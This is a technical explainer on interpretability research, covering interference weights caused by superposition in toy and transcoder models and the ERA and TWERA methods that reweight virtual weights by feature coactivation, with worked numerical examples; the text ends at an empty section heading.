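$$U_{ij} = U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + U_{ij}^{\text{interference}}$$

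For a toy model, the ideal weights come from the circuit the experimenters chose. For a real model, they would be the weights training would find if each pair of features had its own adjustable weight instead of sharing a narrow residual stream with other pairs.

The other definition uses the loss $L$, which measures the model's error on its training task:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

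A weight is real if removing it makes the loss rise, and it is an interference weight if the loss falls or stays the same. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this definition because it classifies the weights that the model has and doesn't require a search for a hidden set of ideal ones.

The definitions often agree. A weight of 0.309 between neighbours in the pentagon differs from its ideal value of 0, and removing it lowers the error on inputs with a single active feature. But there are at least four kinds of weight on which they disagree:

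| Weight | Ideal value | Observed value | Interference by the ideal-weight definition | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | Rises |
| Missing | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged |
| Cancelling | 0 | −0.809 | −0.809 | Can rise |
| Shared by correlated features | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Rises |

A shrunken weight belongs to the intended circuit but is too small. Comparing it with the ideal weight splits it into a real part and an interference part, while under the loss-based definition the whole weight is real. A missing weight is one the network had no room for, so it differs from the ideal, but there is nothing to remove.

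In the pentagon, the cancelling weight runs from feature 2 to feature 5. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with a value of 1. Feature 5 should stay at zero, and it does, because it receives 0.309 from feature 1 and −0.809 from feature 2. The negative weight is not part of the intended circuit, but without it feature 5 would have a false activation of 0.309 on this input. The weight does harm when features 2 and 5 are both active, so its overall effect on the loss depends on how often that happens.

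The last row describes two features that always have the same value $f$. A network can store both in one dimension, with a weight of 0.5 from each feature to itself and 0.5 to the other. Each output is then $0.5f + 0.5f = f$, which is correct. If the ideal is the identity matrix, the weight between the two features counts as interference, but removing it would halve each output. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls such overlap constructive. When features are correlated, the overlap between their directions can reflect the correlation, so activity in one helps to reconstruct the other and a ReLU has no noise to filter out. Many features of language are correlated, so a large weight between overlapping directions is not necessarily a fault.

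The loss-based definition also has a weakness, because it removes only one weight at a time. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that the parts of a network can combine nonlinearly, so a complete causal account of $n$ parts would require an intervention on every subset, or $2^n$ runs of the model. The 20 unwanted weights of the pentagon form about a million subsets. In the example with features 1 and 2, removing the weight of −0.809 creates a false activation in feature 5, but removing it together with the weight of 0.309 from feature 1 does not, so adding up the effects of separate removals would give the wrong answer.

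Both definitions are also impractical for a large model. To find the ideal weights, researchers would have to store a weight for every pair of features and train all of them on a lot of data. To measure the effect on the loss, they would have to test removing every weight. Anthropic's transcoders have tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that billions will ultimately be necessary, so they also tried indicators that need less computation, some of which use coactivation.

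Another test would be to expand a model into its feature-to-feature weights and continue training those weights directly. Olah and colleagues expect this to remove interference weights, with some caveats. Real features still mix concepts slightly, so the loss may favour keeping some interference unless training includes a small penalty on weights. Training several of the expanded matrices at once could change the features themselves. The model might also learn useful connections that it never had room for, which would count as removing interference under the ideal-weight definition but not under the loss-based one.

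Interference weights still describe real connections in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Whether researchers can ignore these weights depends on their purpose. Olah and colleagues think work on AI alignment can probably ignore them, but they are not fully convinced, and they suggest that the feasibility of global analysis may depend on whether it can.

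### Comparing two random seeds

In their main experiment, Olah and colleagues put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. By the bound above, unit vectors in this model must have unwanted weights with a root mean square of at least 0.2. The team stopped training early because the result then looked more like a real language model. They compared it with results from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues learned features from a one-layer transformer and computed the weights from each feature to the possible output tokens. The distribution of weights in the toy model resembled the one Bricken and colleagues found for a feature that responds to Hebrew text.

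The team then trained a second toy model with a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sampled data. They plotted each weight in one model against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree.

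This happens because the five features can be arranged around the pentagon in 12 different orders, which all work equally well if the features are equally important and independent. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours in half of these orders, so the weight between them may be 0.309 with one seed, where they are neighbours, and −0.809 with another, where they aren't. The weight from feature 1 to itself is 1 with both seeds.

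Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, had already noticed similar scatter plots for two language models during the work on *Towards Monosemanticity*. The intended circuits in those models were unknown, so the plots were only suggestive evidence of interference. In the toy model, interference that the experimenters can identify produces the same pattern, which supports that interpretation.

Comparing seeds looks like a promising way to detect interference, but it requires training the language model twice and then matching the features of the two models. In a toy model, the features match by construction. Agreement between seeds also does not prove that a weight is real. Olah and colleagues found that for some target circuits, both models learn the same arrangement of features, so their interference weights agree too.

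### Why a size threshold fails

If interference weights were always small, researchers could ignore small weights. The first toy model makes this look easier than it is, because every real weight has the same ideal value of 1. In some versions of the model, interference weights also stay below a certain size, as they did when Olah and colleagues made each feature active on only 0.1% of inputs and trained to convergence.

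Language models are less convenient. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, whose real and interference weights overlap in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a more complicated target and used separate matrices to write to and read from the narrow layer:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{up} W_{down}\, x + b)$$

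The matrix $A$ describes the intended circuit, and the product $W_{up} W_{down}$ contains the observed weights. The 128 features share 16 dimensions, and each feature is active on 30% of inputs. $A$ has 8 blocks along the diagonal. A tenth of the entries within the blocks are random values between 0 and 1, and all other entries of $A$ are 0. If the blocks are equal in size, only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections belong to the intended circuit. Every entry of $v$ is −0.1.

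In this model the real weights overlapped strongly with the interference weights, and two seeds disagreed much as before. But the team had to search for a suitable target, because many choices of $A$ gave no overlap or led both seeds to the same solution. The pattern also disappeared when they trained the chosen version to convergence. The experiment therefore shows only that superposition can produce such an overlap.

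The problem probably gets worse in large models, because there are so many more pairs of features than real connections. Suppose that a model has a million real weights, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a trillion interference weights, which follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Threshold | Real weights lost | Interference weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200,000 | about 32 million |
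| 0.25 | 250,000 | about 287,000 |
| 0.30 | 300,000 | about 1,000 |

A high threshold gives a clean list but leaves out nearly a third of the circuit. The numbers are illustrative, and the result would be worse if the interference weights had a wider spread or more extreme values.

A more ambitious idea is to reconstruct the ideal weights from the observed ones. Compressed sensing can recover a long list of mostly zero values from a much shorter list of measurements, but it normally requires each measurement to be a weighted sum of the original values. Olah and colleagues doubt that weights combine in this way. Suppose a network has to multiply two features by 2 and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 multiplies both features correctly, whereas adding the weights of the two circuits would give 4. The shared weight is closer to the maximum of the two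 weights, and standard compressed sensing does not apply to a maximum.

All these toy results are provisional. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a few minutes of a colleague's talk at a lab meeting.

### Unused weights in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused connections in their 18-layer research model. They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally over the layers, from the pruned attribution graphs for addition prompts. They computed the virtual weights of all these features' incoming and outgoing connections, then checked which pairs of features were ever active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

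If two features never coactivate in a dataset, a positive virtual weight between them has no effect on the target's activation anywhere in that dataset. When the source is inactive, it contributes nothing. When the source is active, the target is inactive, and it would also have been inactive without the source, because removing a positive input can only lower its pre-activation.

Most of the weights were small, and among the smallest, the share of feature pairs that ever coactivated was often below 10%. That might not matter much, since few people would build an explanation on tiny weights. More importantly, a significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, also connected features that never coactivated on 150 million tokens. Someone who sorted the connections by weight would therefore find unused ones at the top of the list.

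Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but does not prove it. The sample may not include the tokens on which a connection matters. Their reasoning also does not apply to negative weights, since a strong negative weight may be what keeps the target inactive. Many large negative weights connected pairs that never coactivated, which would be expected even without interference.

The share of unused weights could also be different in a sample from all features, because features for arithmetic may coactivate with the rest of the model's features less often than, say, features for common grammar. The measurement also doesn't show how the weights affect the loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* acknowledges that the earlier work offered no further evidence that the unused weights were interference. The paper also attributes the measurement to Claude 3.5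 Haiku, although the appendix it cites describes the 18-layer model.

### Interference is not context dependence

Ameisen and colleagues use "interference" for large virtual weights between features that never activate together. They discuss influence through attention separately, and TWERA, their reweighting by coactivation, leaves it out. This interference is sometimes confused with the effects of attention and normalisation. For example, Golimblevskaia and colleagues write that Ameisen and colleagues found "interference from context-dependent components of the architecture" and introduced TWERA to address it.

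The examples in *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia and colleagues) seem to include both problems. One feature in the model Gemma-2-2B responds to forms of the word "all", yet the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens is related to "all", and none activates the feature when the model processes it alone, so this looks like interference. Another feature responds to Python plotting code. It has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense, but those words alone do not activate it. This connection may well be real and depend on the surrounding code.

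Interference can occur without dependence on context. The toy models have no attention and no normalisation, so the weight of 0.309 between neighbours in the pentagon has the same wrong value on every input. A more realistic example is the weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer language model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which lies on a direct path that does not pass through attention. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so badly learned features cannot be the cause.

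Context can also change a connection without any interference. In the earlier example, a connection with a virtual weight of 0.5 and an output-value weight of −1.5 changes sign with self-attention. This can happen even if no other feature uses the two dimensions involved. For instance, the source could write $(1, 0)$ and the target could read with the encoder vector $(0.5, 1)$, while the head adds −1.5 times the first coordinate to the second.

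| | Interference | Context dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too few dimensions for the number of features | Attention and normalisation |
| Possible without attention and normalisation? | Yes | No |
| Possible with a separate dimension for every feature? | No | Yes |

Both problems can affect the same virtual weight, and correcting one does not fix the other. Coactivation statistics can lower the rank of a connection between two features that never occur together, but they contain no information about where a head attends. In the one-layer model, for instance, the newline feature has large weights from token positions that attention almost entirely cancels. Every token has a position, so those positions coactivate with the feature whenever it is active at them, and a check for coactivation alone would not filter out the misleading weights.

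## Reweighting virtual weights by coactivation: ERA and TWERA

Virtual weights come from the parameters alone, so data is needed to show which features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways to use this data. One is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain, such as addition problems. The other is to keep all the features and multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target feature is active. This second method has two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA).

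### Averaging the attribution on one token

On a single token, a source contributes $a_i V_{ij}$ to the target's pre-activation through the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues derived this attribution on the assumption that the target is active, which allowed them to ignore the ReLU. If the target is inactive, the source still adds to its pre-activation, but the target has no output for the source to have contributed to. ERA therefore leaves these tokens out, using an indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ that equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The average over a dataset is

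$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i V_{ij}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

The virtual weight is the same on every token, so we can move it outside the expectation. The remaining expectation is a statistic of the two features' activations.

The expectation runs over all tokens in the dataset, and those with an inactive target count as zero. ERA therefore also depends on how common the target is:

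$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = P(a_j > 0)\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_i \mid a_j > 0\big]\; V_{ij}$$

Suppose the virtual weight is 1 and the source has an activation of 10 whenever the target is active. The source then adds 10 to the target's input each time. But ERA is 1 if the target is active on a tenth of all tokens, and 0.00001 if it is active on one token in a million.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* credits ERA to Dunefsky and colleagues and describes TWERA as Anthropic's variant. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the attribution for one token, and averaging it gives ERA. Ameisen and colleagues compare ERA to an average of many attribution graphs that includes only the residual-direct part of edges within one token position.

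### Weighting tokens by the target's activation

ERA gives equal weight to every token on which the target is active, whether the target barely passes its threshold or is at its strongest. Ameisen and colleagues object that small activations are often polysemantic. A feature that clearly represents one concept when strongly active may also respond weakly to unrelated text. They saw something similar in the model's own neurons, which were easier to interpret at higher activations. If a source is active only when the target responds weakly to unrelated text, their connection is of little use for understanding the target's main role.

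TWERA gives such tokens less influence. It replaces the indicator with the target's activation and divides by the target's average activation:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The ratio is a weighted average of the source's activation. For a dataset of $N$ tokens,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t\, a_i(t), \qquad p_t = \frac{a_j(t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{N} a_j(s)}$$

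The weights $p_t$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they work as probabilities. The ratio is the source's expected activation on a token drawn at random with probability proportional to the target's activation. A token on which the target has an activation of 10 is five times as likely to be drawn as one on which it has an activation of 2, and a token on which the target is inactive is never drawn. Multiplying the ratio by $V_{ij}$ gives the source's average contribution to the target on tokens drawn this way.

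Weak activations can still dominate if there are enough of them. Suppose a target has an activation of 4 on 1,000 tokens and 20 on another 50. The weak tokens have about 95% of the weight under ERA and $4{,}000 / 5{,}000$, or 80%, under TWERA. Weighting by the square of the activation would reduce this to about 44%, but the derivation contains no reason to prefer one power over another.

### An example with ten tokens

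In a hypothetical dataset of ten tokens, the target feature has activations of 1, 2 and 5 on tokens 1 to 3 and is inactive on the rest. Source A has a large virtual weight but is active only on some of tokens 4 to 10. Source B is active only on token 2. Source C has a tiny virtual weight and is highly active on tokens 1 to 3 only.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | ERA | TWERA |
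|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.03 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

For ERA, source B's activations sum to 2 over the tokens where the target is active. Dividing by all ten tokens gives 0.2, and multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.08. The same calculation for C is $30/10 \times 0.03 = 0.09$.

For TWERA, the target's activations sum to 8. The products of the source and target activations sum to $2 \times 2 = 4$ for B and $10 \times (1 + 2 + 5) = 80$ for C. The values are therefore $4/8 \times 0.40 = 0.20$ for B and $80/8 \times 0.03 = 0.30$ for C. Both methods reverse the order of the raw weights.

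ERA and TWERA agree on the order here, but they would not if B's activation of 2 moved from token 2 to token 3, where the target is strongest. B's TWERA would then rise to $10/8 \times 0.40 = 0.50$, putting B ahead of C. Moving the activation to token 1 would instead lower B's TWERA to 0.10. B's ERA would stay at 0.08 in both cases.

A high average contribution also doesn't imply a large contribution on a particular token. On token 2, B adds 0.8 to the target's pre-activation and C adds only 0.3. C has the higher average because it adds 0.3 every time, but that constant contribution can't explain why the target is stronger on token 3 than on token 1. C is an invented example, though Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with strong TWERA values.

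The definition also allows a check on how much of the target these sources explain. With a JumpReLU, an active target's activation equals its pre-activation, which is the sum of all its inputs. If we average that sum with the same weights as TWERA, we get

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} = \frac{1 + 4 + 25}{8} = 3.75$$

B and C together account for 0.50 of this, or about 13%. The rest must come from other features, token embeddings, attention, reconstruction errors or a bias. Given a list of a feature's largest TWERA values, a reader could use this total to see how much the list leaves out.

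### What reweighting changes

Feature activations are never negative, so neither method changes the sign of a virtual weight. A virtual weight of zero stays at zero, and a pair of features that never coactivates gets zero however large its virtual weight. This removes the unused connections that are the main concern here, but it also removes negative weights that work by keeping the target feature inactive.

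Reweighting also solves a problem of scale, separate from interference. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoder vectors doesn't change the transcoder's output. It doesn't change the training loss that Ameisen and colleagues use either, because the sparsity penalty depends on the activation times the length of the decoder vectors. The scale of a feature is therefore partly arbitrary, and raw virtual weights depend on it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a source with decoder vector $(3, 1)$, an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 5 added 10 to the target. After rescaling, it would have decoder vector $(1.5, 0.5)$, an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 2.5, and it would still add 10. Its ERA and TWERA values would not change.

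Doubling the target's encoder vector doubles all its incoming ERA and TWERA values. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs to one target, but it can affect comparisons between targets.

Similarly, the denominator in TWERA, $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$, is the same for all inputs to one target, so leaving it out would not change their ranking. When a researcher ranks the targets of one source, however, each target has its own denominator. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to each of two targets, one rare and one common in a dataset of 1,000 tokens. Both targets have an activation of 10 when active, and the source has an activation of 4 on the tokens where it is active together with either target.

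| | Rare target | Common target |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the target active | 1 | 100 |
| Tokens with both features active | 1 | 10 |
| ERA | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| TWERA without its denominator | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| TWERA | 2.0 | 0.2 |

ERA ranks the common target first because the source contributes to it on more tokens. TWERA ranks the rare target first because the source contributes every time the rare target is active, but only one time in ten when the common target is active. ERA is better for finding where a source has most of its direct effect across a corpus, and TWERA is better for finding which features depend most on the source when they are active.

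### Computing both in a single pass

In both formulas the virtual weight is outside the expectation, so a researcher can collect the activation statistics first and multiply by the weights at the end. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this procedure for a different score that splits in the same way. For ERA and TWERA, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model and the transcoder on the corpus, and list the active features at each token.
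2. For each active feature $j$, add $a_j$ to a running total $M_j$.
3. For each pair of features active on the same token, with the source in an earlier layer than the target, add $a_i a_j$ to a total $S_{ij}$ and $a_i$ to a total $R_{ij}$.
4. After the last token, compute $V_{ij}$ for the pairs that occurred. TWERA is $V_{ij} S_{ij} / M_j$, and ERA is $V_{ij} R_{ij} / N$.

Several machines can process different parts of the corpus and then add their totals. In the one-layer model, the team used this kind of pass to score all 331 million virtual weights on about 537 million tokens. Storing one statistic for every weight takes about 1.3 gigabytes, at 4 bytes per entry.

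Larger transcoders need much more memory. The 10-million-feature transcoder for the 18-layer model has about 50 trillion possible feature pairs, so a full table would take about 200 terabytes per statistic. The same table for Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder would take about 1,800 terabytes.

Few features are active at once, so there is no need to store the full table. A token with 88 active features, the average for the smaller of these transcoders, has at most 3,828 pairs. A token with 235, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has at most 27,495. At 88 active features per token, a corpus of 150 million tokens would produce up to 574 billion additions to $S_{ij}$. If every addition involved a new pair, storing each total with its two feature numbers would take about 7 terabytes. The real figure would be lower because many pairs occur repeatedly.

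Choosing the targets in advance takes far less memory and computation. For each statistic, the inputs to one feature need a list of 10 million totals, which takes 40 megabytes, and the inputs to 1,000 features need 40 gigabytes. The program only needs to update these lists on tokens where a chosen target is active.

### The "Say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate TWERA with the "Say a game name" feature mentioned earlier. When they sorted its connections by TWERA instead of raw virtual weight, many more of the top ones made sense. The list kept the most interpretable connections from the original, to another "Say a game name" feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and lost many of the unrelated ones.

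Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the virtual weights contained useful information that interference had obscured. The example supports this, but it covers only one feature and relies on an informal judgement of which connections make sense. A stronger test would take a random sample of features and ask raters to judge connections from both lists without knowing which list each came from. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar blind comparison for the features themselves.

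Comparing TWERA with a list sorted by coactivation alone would also help. Features that are active on the same tokens often have related meanings, whether or not one affects the other, so some of the improvement may appear even without the virtual weights.

### Ranking the targets of a feature

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary attempt to use TWERA downstream, to find out what a feature does from the later features it acts on. The team asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to stand for "green". They responded to similar texts and directly promoted similar output tokens. But suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change the answer.

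Their strongest targets by TWERA were different. The feature that affected the answer was connected to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. The team therefore asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed this second feature. The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is better evidence than a list that looks sensible, because the team used the TWERA ranking to choose a new prompt on which the feature should matter, and it did.

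The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. Its rankings were scored so that 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

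| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its top targets by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the texts alone, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than chance. Adding the TWERA-ranked targets helped more than adding the output tokens, though even the best score is far from 0. Ten groups are also too few for a precise estimate. The comparison shows that a feature's targets can be informative, but not that TWERA is the best way to choose them, because Anthropic did not include targets ranked by raw virtual weight or ERA.

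### Influence through attention

ERA and TWERA cover only the residual-direct path, so they address unused connections but not the effects of attention. In the earlier example, self-attention changed a source's total contribution from +0.7 to −0.8. If that source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, TWERA is +1.0 in both cases.

TWERA is zero for some important connections. In the earlier acronym example, features for the word "Digital" act through attention heads on features at a later token. If the two features are never active on the same token, their TWERA is zero, even though one helps activate the other. A zero therefore means that the residual-direct path contributed nothing in the dataset, but the source may still act on the target from another position.

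Normalisation would be easier to include. If the encoder reads the stream after normalisation, a researcher could divide the source's activation on each token by that token's normalisation denominator before averaging. The virtual weight would still be constant, so it could stay outside the expectation.

To include attention as well, one could average whole edges from attribution graphs. A target-weighted version would be

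$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\Big[a_j(t) \sum_{s \le t} a_i(s)\, w_{i,s \to j,t}\Big]}{\mathbb{E}_t[a_j(t)]}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the positions of the source and target, and $w_{i,s \to j,t}$ is the full connection between them on that text. If only the residual-direct path contributes, the formula reduces to TWERA. Otherwise it also includes sources on earlier tokens and all contributions through attention heads. It would then give the "Digital" features a value above zero.

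The full connection differs from prompt to prompt, so we can't take it outside the expectation. TWERA needs only one forward pass to get all the activations for a text, but the full connection also needs a separate backward pass for each target, and a text of 1,000 tokens with 88 active features per token has 88,000 possible targets. The number of pairs also grows, because a target late in the text can have inputs from tens of thousands of active features at earlier positions. These figures are estimates based on the definitions and the average number of active features, not measurements.

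Sampling would make the computation manageable for a single target. A researcher could draw 1,000 tokens in proportion to the target's activation, run one backward pass from the target on each, and average the edges. This would estimate $\bar{A}_{ij}$ for all sources at once, though finding the tokens would also require forward passes. However, the sample could easily miss sources that matter only in rare contexts.

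Averaging can also hide large effects that cancel. If the contexts with contributions of +0.7 and −0.8 have equal weight, the average is −0.05, and the connection looks negligible although it matters in both. Recording how much each edge varies across contexts, or averaging separately for each head, would reveal some of these cases.

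## How the corrected weights depend on the data

A TWERA value is the product of a virtual weight, which is the same on all text, and a coactivation factor, $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$, which depends on the text. Using a different corpus with the same model and transcoder will therefore give different values, and may change the ranking of a feature's inputs.

### Which factor sets the ranking

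Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $C_{ij}$ for the coactivation factor,

$$\log |V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}| = \log |V_{ij}| + \log C_{ij}$$

The ranking of a target's inputs depends mostly on whichever varies more among them, the virtual weight or the coactivation factor. If the virtual weights differ by a factor of 3 and the coactivation factors by a factor of 1,000, the order comes almost entirely from the data.

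Ameisen and colleagues plotted TWERA values alongside raw virtual weights and found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on coactivation and changes which connections look important, well beyond removing the large unused ones. They did not measure how much the virtual weights and coactivation each contribute to the ranking.

The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a rough idea of how much the data affects a related score, effectiveness, which estimates how much removing a weight changes the model's output. For connections from a token to an output, effectiveness is proportional to the squared weight times a data statistic. Among the weights from the token "IN", the largest is about three times the median size, which becomes a factor of 9 after squaring. The largest effectiveness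 is 10,000 times the median, so the data statistic must account for most of the difference, a factor of roughly 1,000. This estimate is crude because the connection with the median weight need not have the median effectiveness. In addition, the statistic measures the probability the model assigns to the target token, not how strongly two features coactivate.

A tiny weight with a high TWERA value may be interference. In a residual stream with 256 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{256} = 0.06$, positive or negative. If the source has an activation of 20 whenever the target is active, this accidental overlap produces a TWERA of 1.2. A useful connection with a weight of 0.5 and a source activation of 2 has a TWERA of only 1.0. The model does add 1.2 to the target's pre-activation, but that doesn't mean training created the overlap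 for this purpose. Reweighting removes interference between features that never coactivate, but it can rank interference between features that often coactivate above useful connections.

Training should limit this problem, because overlap does the most harm between features that are often active together. In the two-group toy model of Olah and colleagues, the weights have a smaller spread within each group, which fits this. Nobody has reported whether the small weights with strong TWERA values in the 18-layer model are useful or accidental.

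### A different mix of text

The earlier ten-token example shows how a change in the text alone can reverse a ranking. Source B had a virtual weight of 0.40 and was active only on token 2, while source C had a virtual weight of 0.03 and an activation of 10 on all three tokens where the target was active. Suppose a different corpus has another passage in place of the one around token 3. The target still has an activation of 5 there, but source B now has an activation of 2, and the target's other inputs supply correspondingly less. B's new value is

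$$\frac{2 \times 2 + 5 \times 2}{8} \times 0.40 = 0.70$$

B's TWERA doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 and passes C's, which stays at 0.30. B's ERA also doubles, from 0.08 to 0.16, and passes C's 0.09. The model and all its virtual weights are the same as before.

In a large corpus, such changes come from the proportions of different kinds of text. If domain $k$ (code, say, or news) makes up a share $q_k$ of the tokens, and the target has an average activation of $m_k$ there, then

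$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \sum_k r_k\, V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA},k}, \qquad r_k = \frac{q_k m_k}{\sum_l q_l m_l}$$

TWERA on the whole corpus is the average of its values in the separate domains, weighted by each domain's share of the target's total activation. That share can differ a lot from the domain's share of the tokens. Suppose a corpus is 90% prose and 10% code. Source P has a TWERA of 2 in prose and 0 in code, and source Q has 0 in prose and 3 in code.

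| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Target equally active in prose and code | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Target ten times as active in code | 0.95 | 1.58 |

In the second row, a tenth of the text supplies more than half of the target's activation and puts Q first.

Adding text on which the target is never active leaves all its incoming TWERA values unchanged. It lowers all the incoming ERA values by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. A target that is active only in Python code should therefore have much the same list of inputs on any corpus with enough ordinary Python. The list varies more between corpora when the target is active in many kinds of text, because it then depends on how much each kind contributes.

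There is often no obvious corpus for computing TWERA's averages. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder for their 18-layer model on pretraining text only, because the model had no later training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data. One could compute TWERA on pretraining data, finetuning data, or people's conversations with the finished model, and each would give different averages.

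### Common causes

Features that respond to the same token will often coactivate, even if they have little influence on each other. In the acronym example, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts.

Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 tokens, and the source has an activation of 5 on that word and is inactive elsewhere. If the target is also active only on that word, the coactivation factor is 5. If the target's activation were independent of the source's, the factor would be the source's average activation over the corpus, $5/10{,}000 = 0.0005$. The shared word makes the factor 10,000 times larger, and this increase would be the same even if the model had no connection between the features.

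A virtual weight of zero would identify such a pair, but unrelated features usually overlap a little. With an accidental weight of 0.06, the features in this example get a TWERA of 0.30. If the target typically has an activation of 12, it would be active without this contribution. A researcher can see this by comparing each TWERA value with the target's total input, but not from the order of the list.

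One possible change is to subtract the coactivation that independence would produce:

$$\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} - \mathbb{E}[a_i]\right) V_{ij}$$

The subtraction would help with sources that are active almost everywhere. A source with an activation of 10 on half of all tokens has a coactivation factor of 5 with every unrelated target, and the subtraction reduces this to zero. It does not remove the effect of common causes, because features that respond to the same word really are correlated.

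### Grouping features without weights

Coactivation can be informative even without virtual weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group features by correlation alone. They use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. The method has four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model, and at each layer keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
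2. Connect two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because they are too general, along with any features left without a connection.
4. Treat each set of features that remain connected as a group.

For a prompt about the capital of China, this produces separate groups for China and for capital cities. The most influential China group was the same for prompts about the country's capital and its currency. The team then tested the groups by setting some features to zero and amplifying others, using a different prompt template from the one that produced the groups. For example, when the team removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table gives the share of attempts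 in which the model's answer fitted the amplified groups.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The concept is the country or word in the question, and the relation is the information requested about it, such as its capital city or past tense. The results for countries and translations are strong for a method that doesn't use the model's weights. But coactivation produced several groups per prompt, and Deng and colleagues also used the effects of removing them to help decide which represented a concept or relation. For the translation and verb tasks, they also merged several influential groups.

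These experiments show that a group affects the output, but not that the connections within it are real. If two features are each active on only one token of the prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 however strongly each activates. Every feature that is active only on "China" therefore correlates perfectly with every other such feature, whether one activates the other or both respond to the word. Since these autoencoders describe the residual stream itself, two features in adjacent layers may also represent the same information, which stayed in the stream between the layers.

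Virtual weights add information about the sign and size of an effect to the coactivation statistics. Suppose source D has the same activations as source C in the ten-token example, but a virtual weight of −0.03 instead of 0.03. A method based on coactivation alone can't distinguish the two sources. TWERA gives C a value of 0.30 and D a value of −0.30, because C excites the target and D inhibits it. If D's weight were 0.003, its TWERA value would be 0.03. Correlation may be enough to find a set of features to steer together, but explaining how one feature produces another requires the weights.

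### What a count of zero proves

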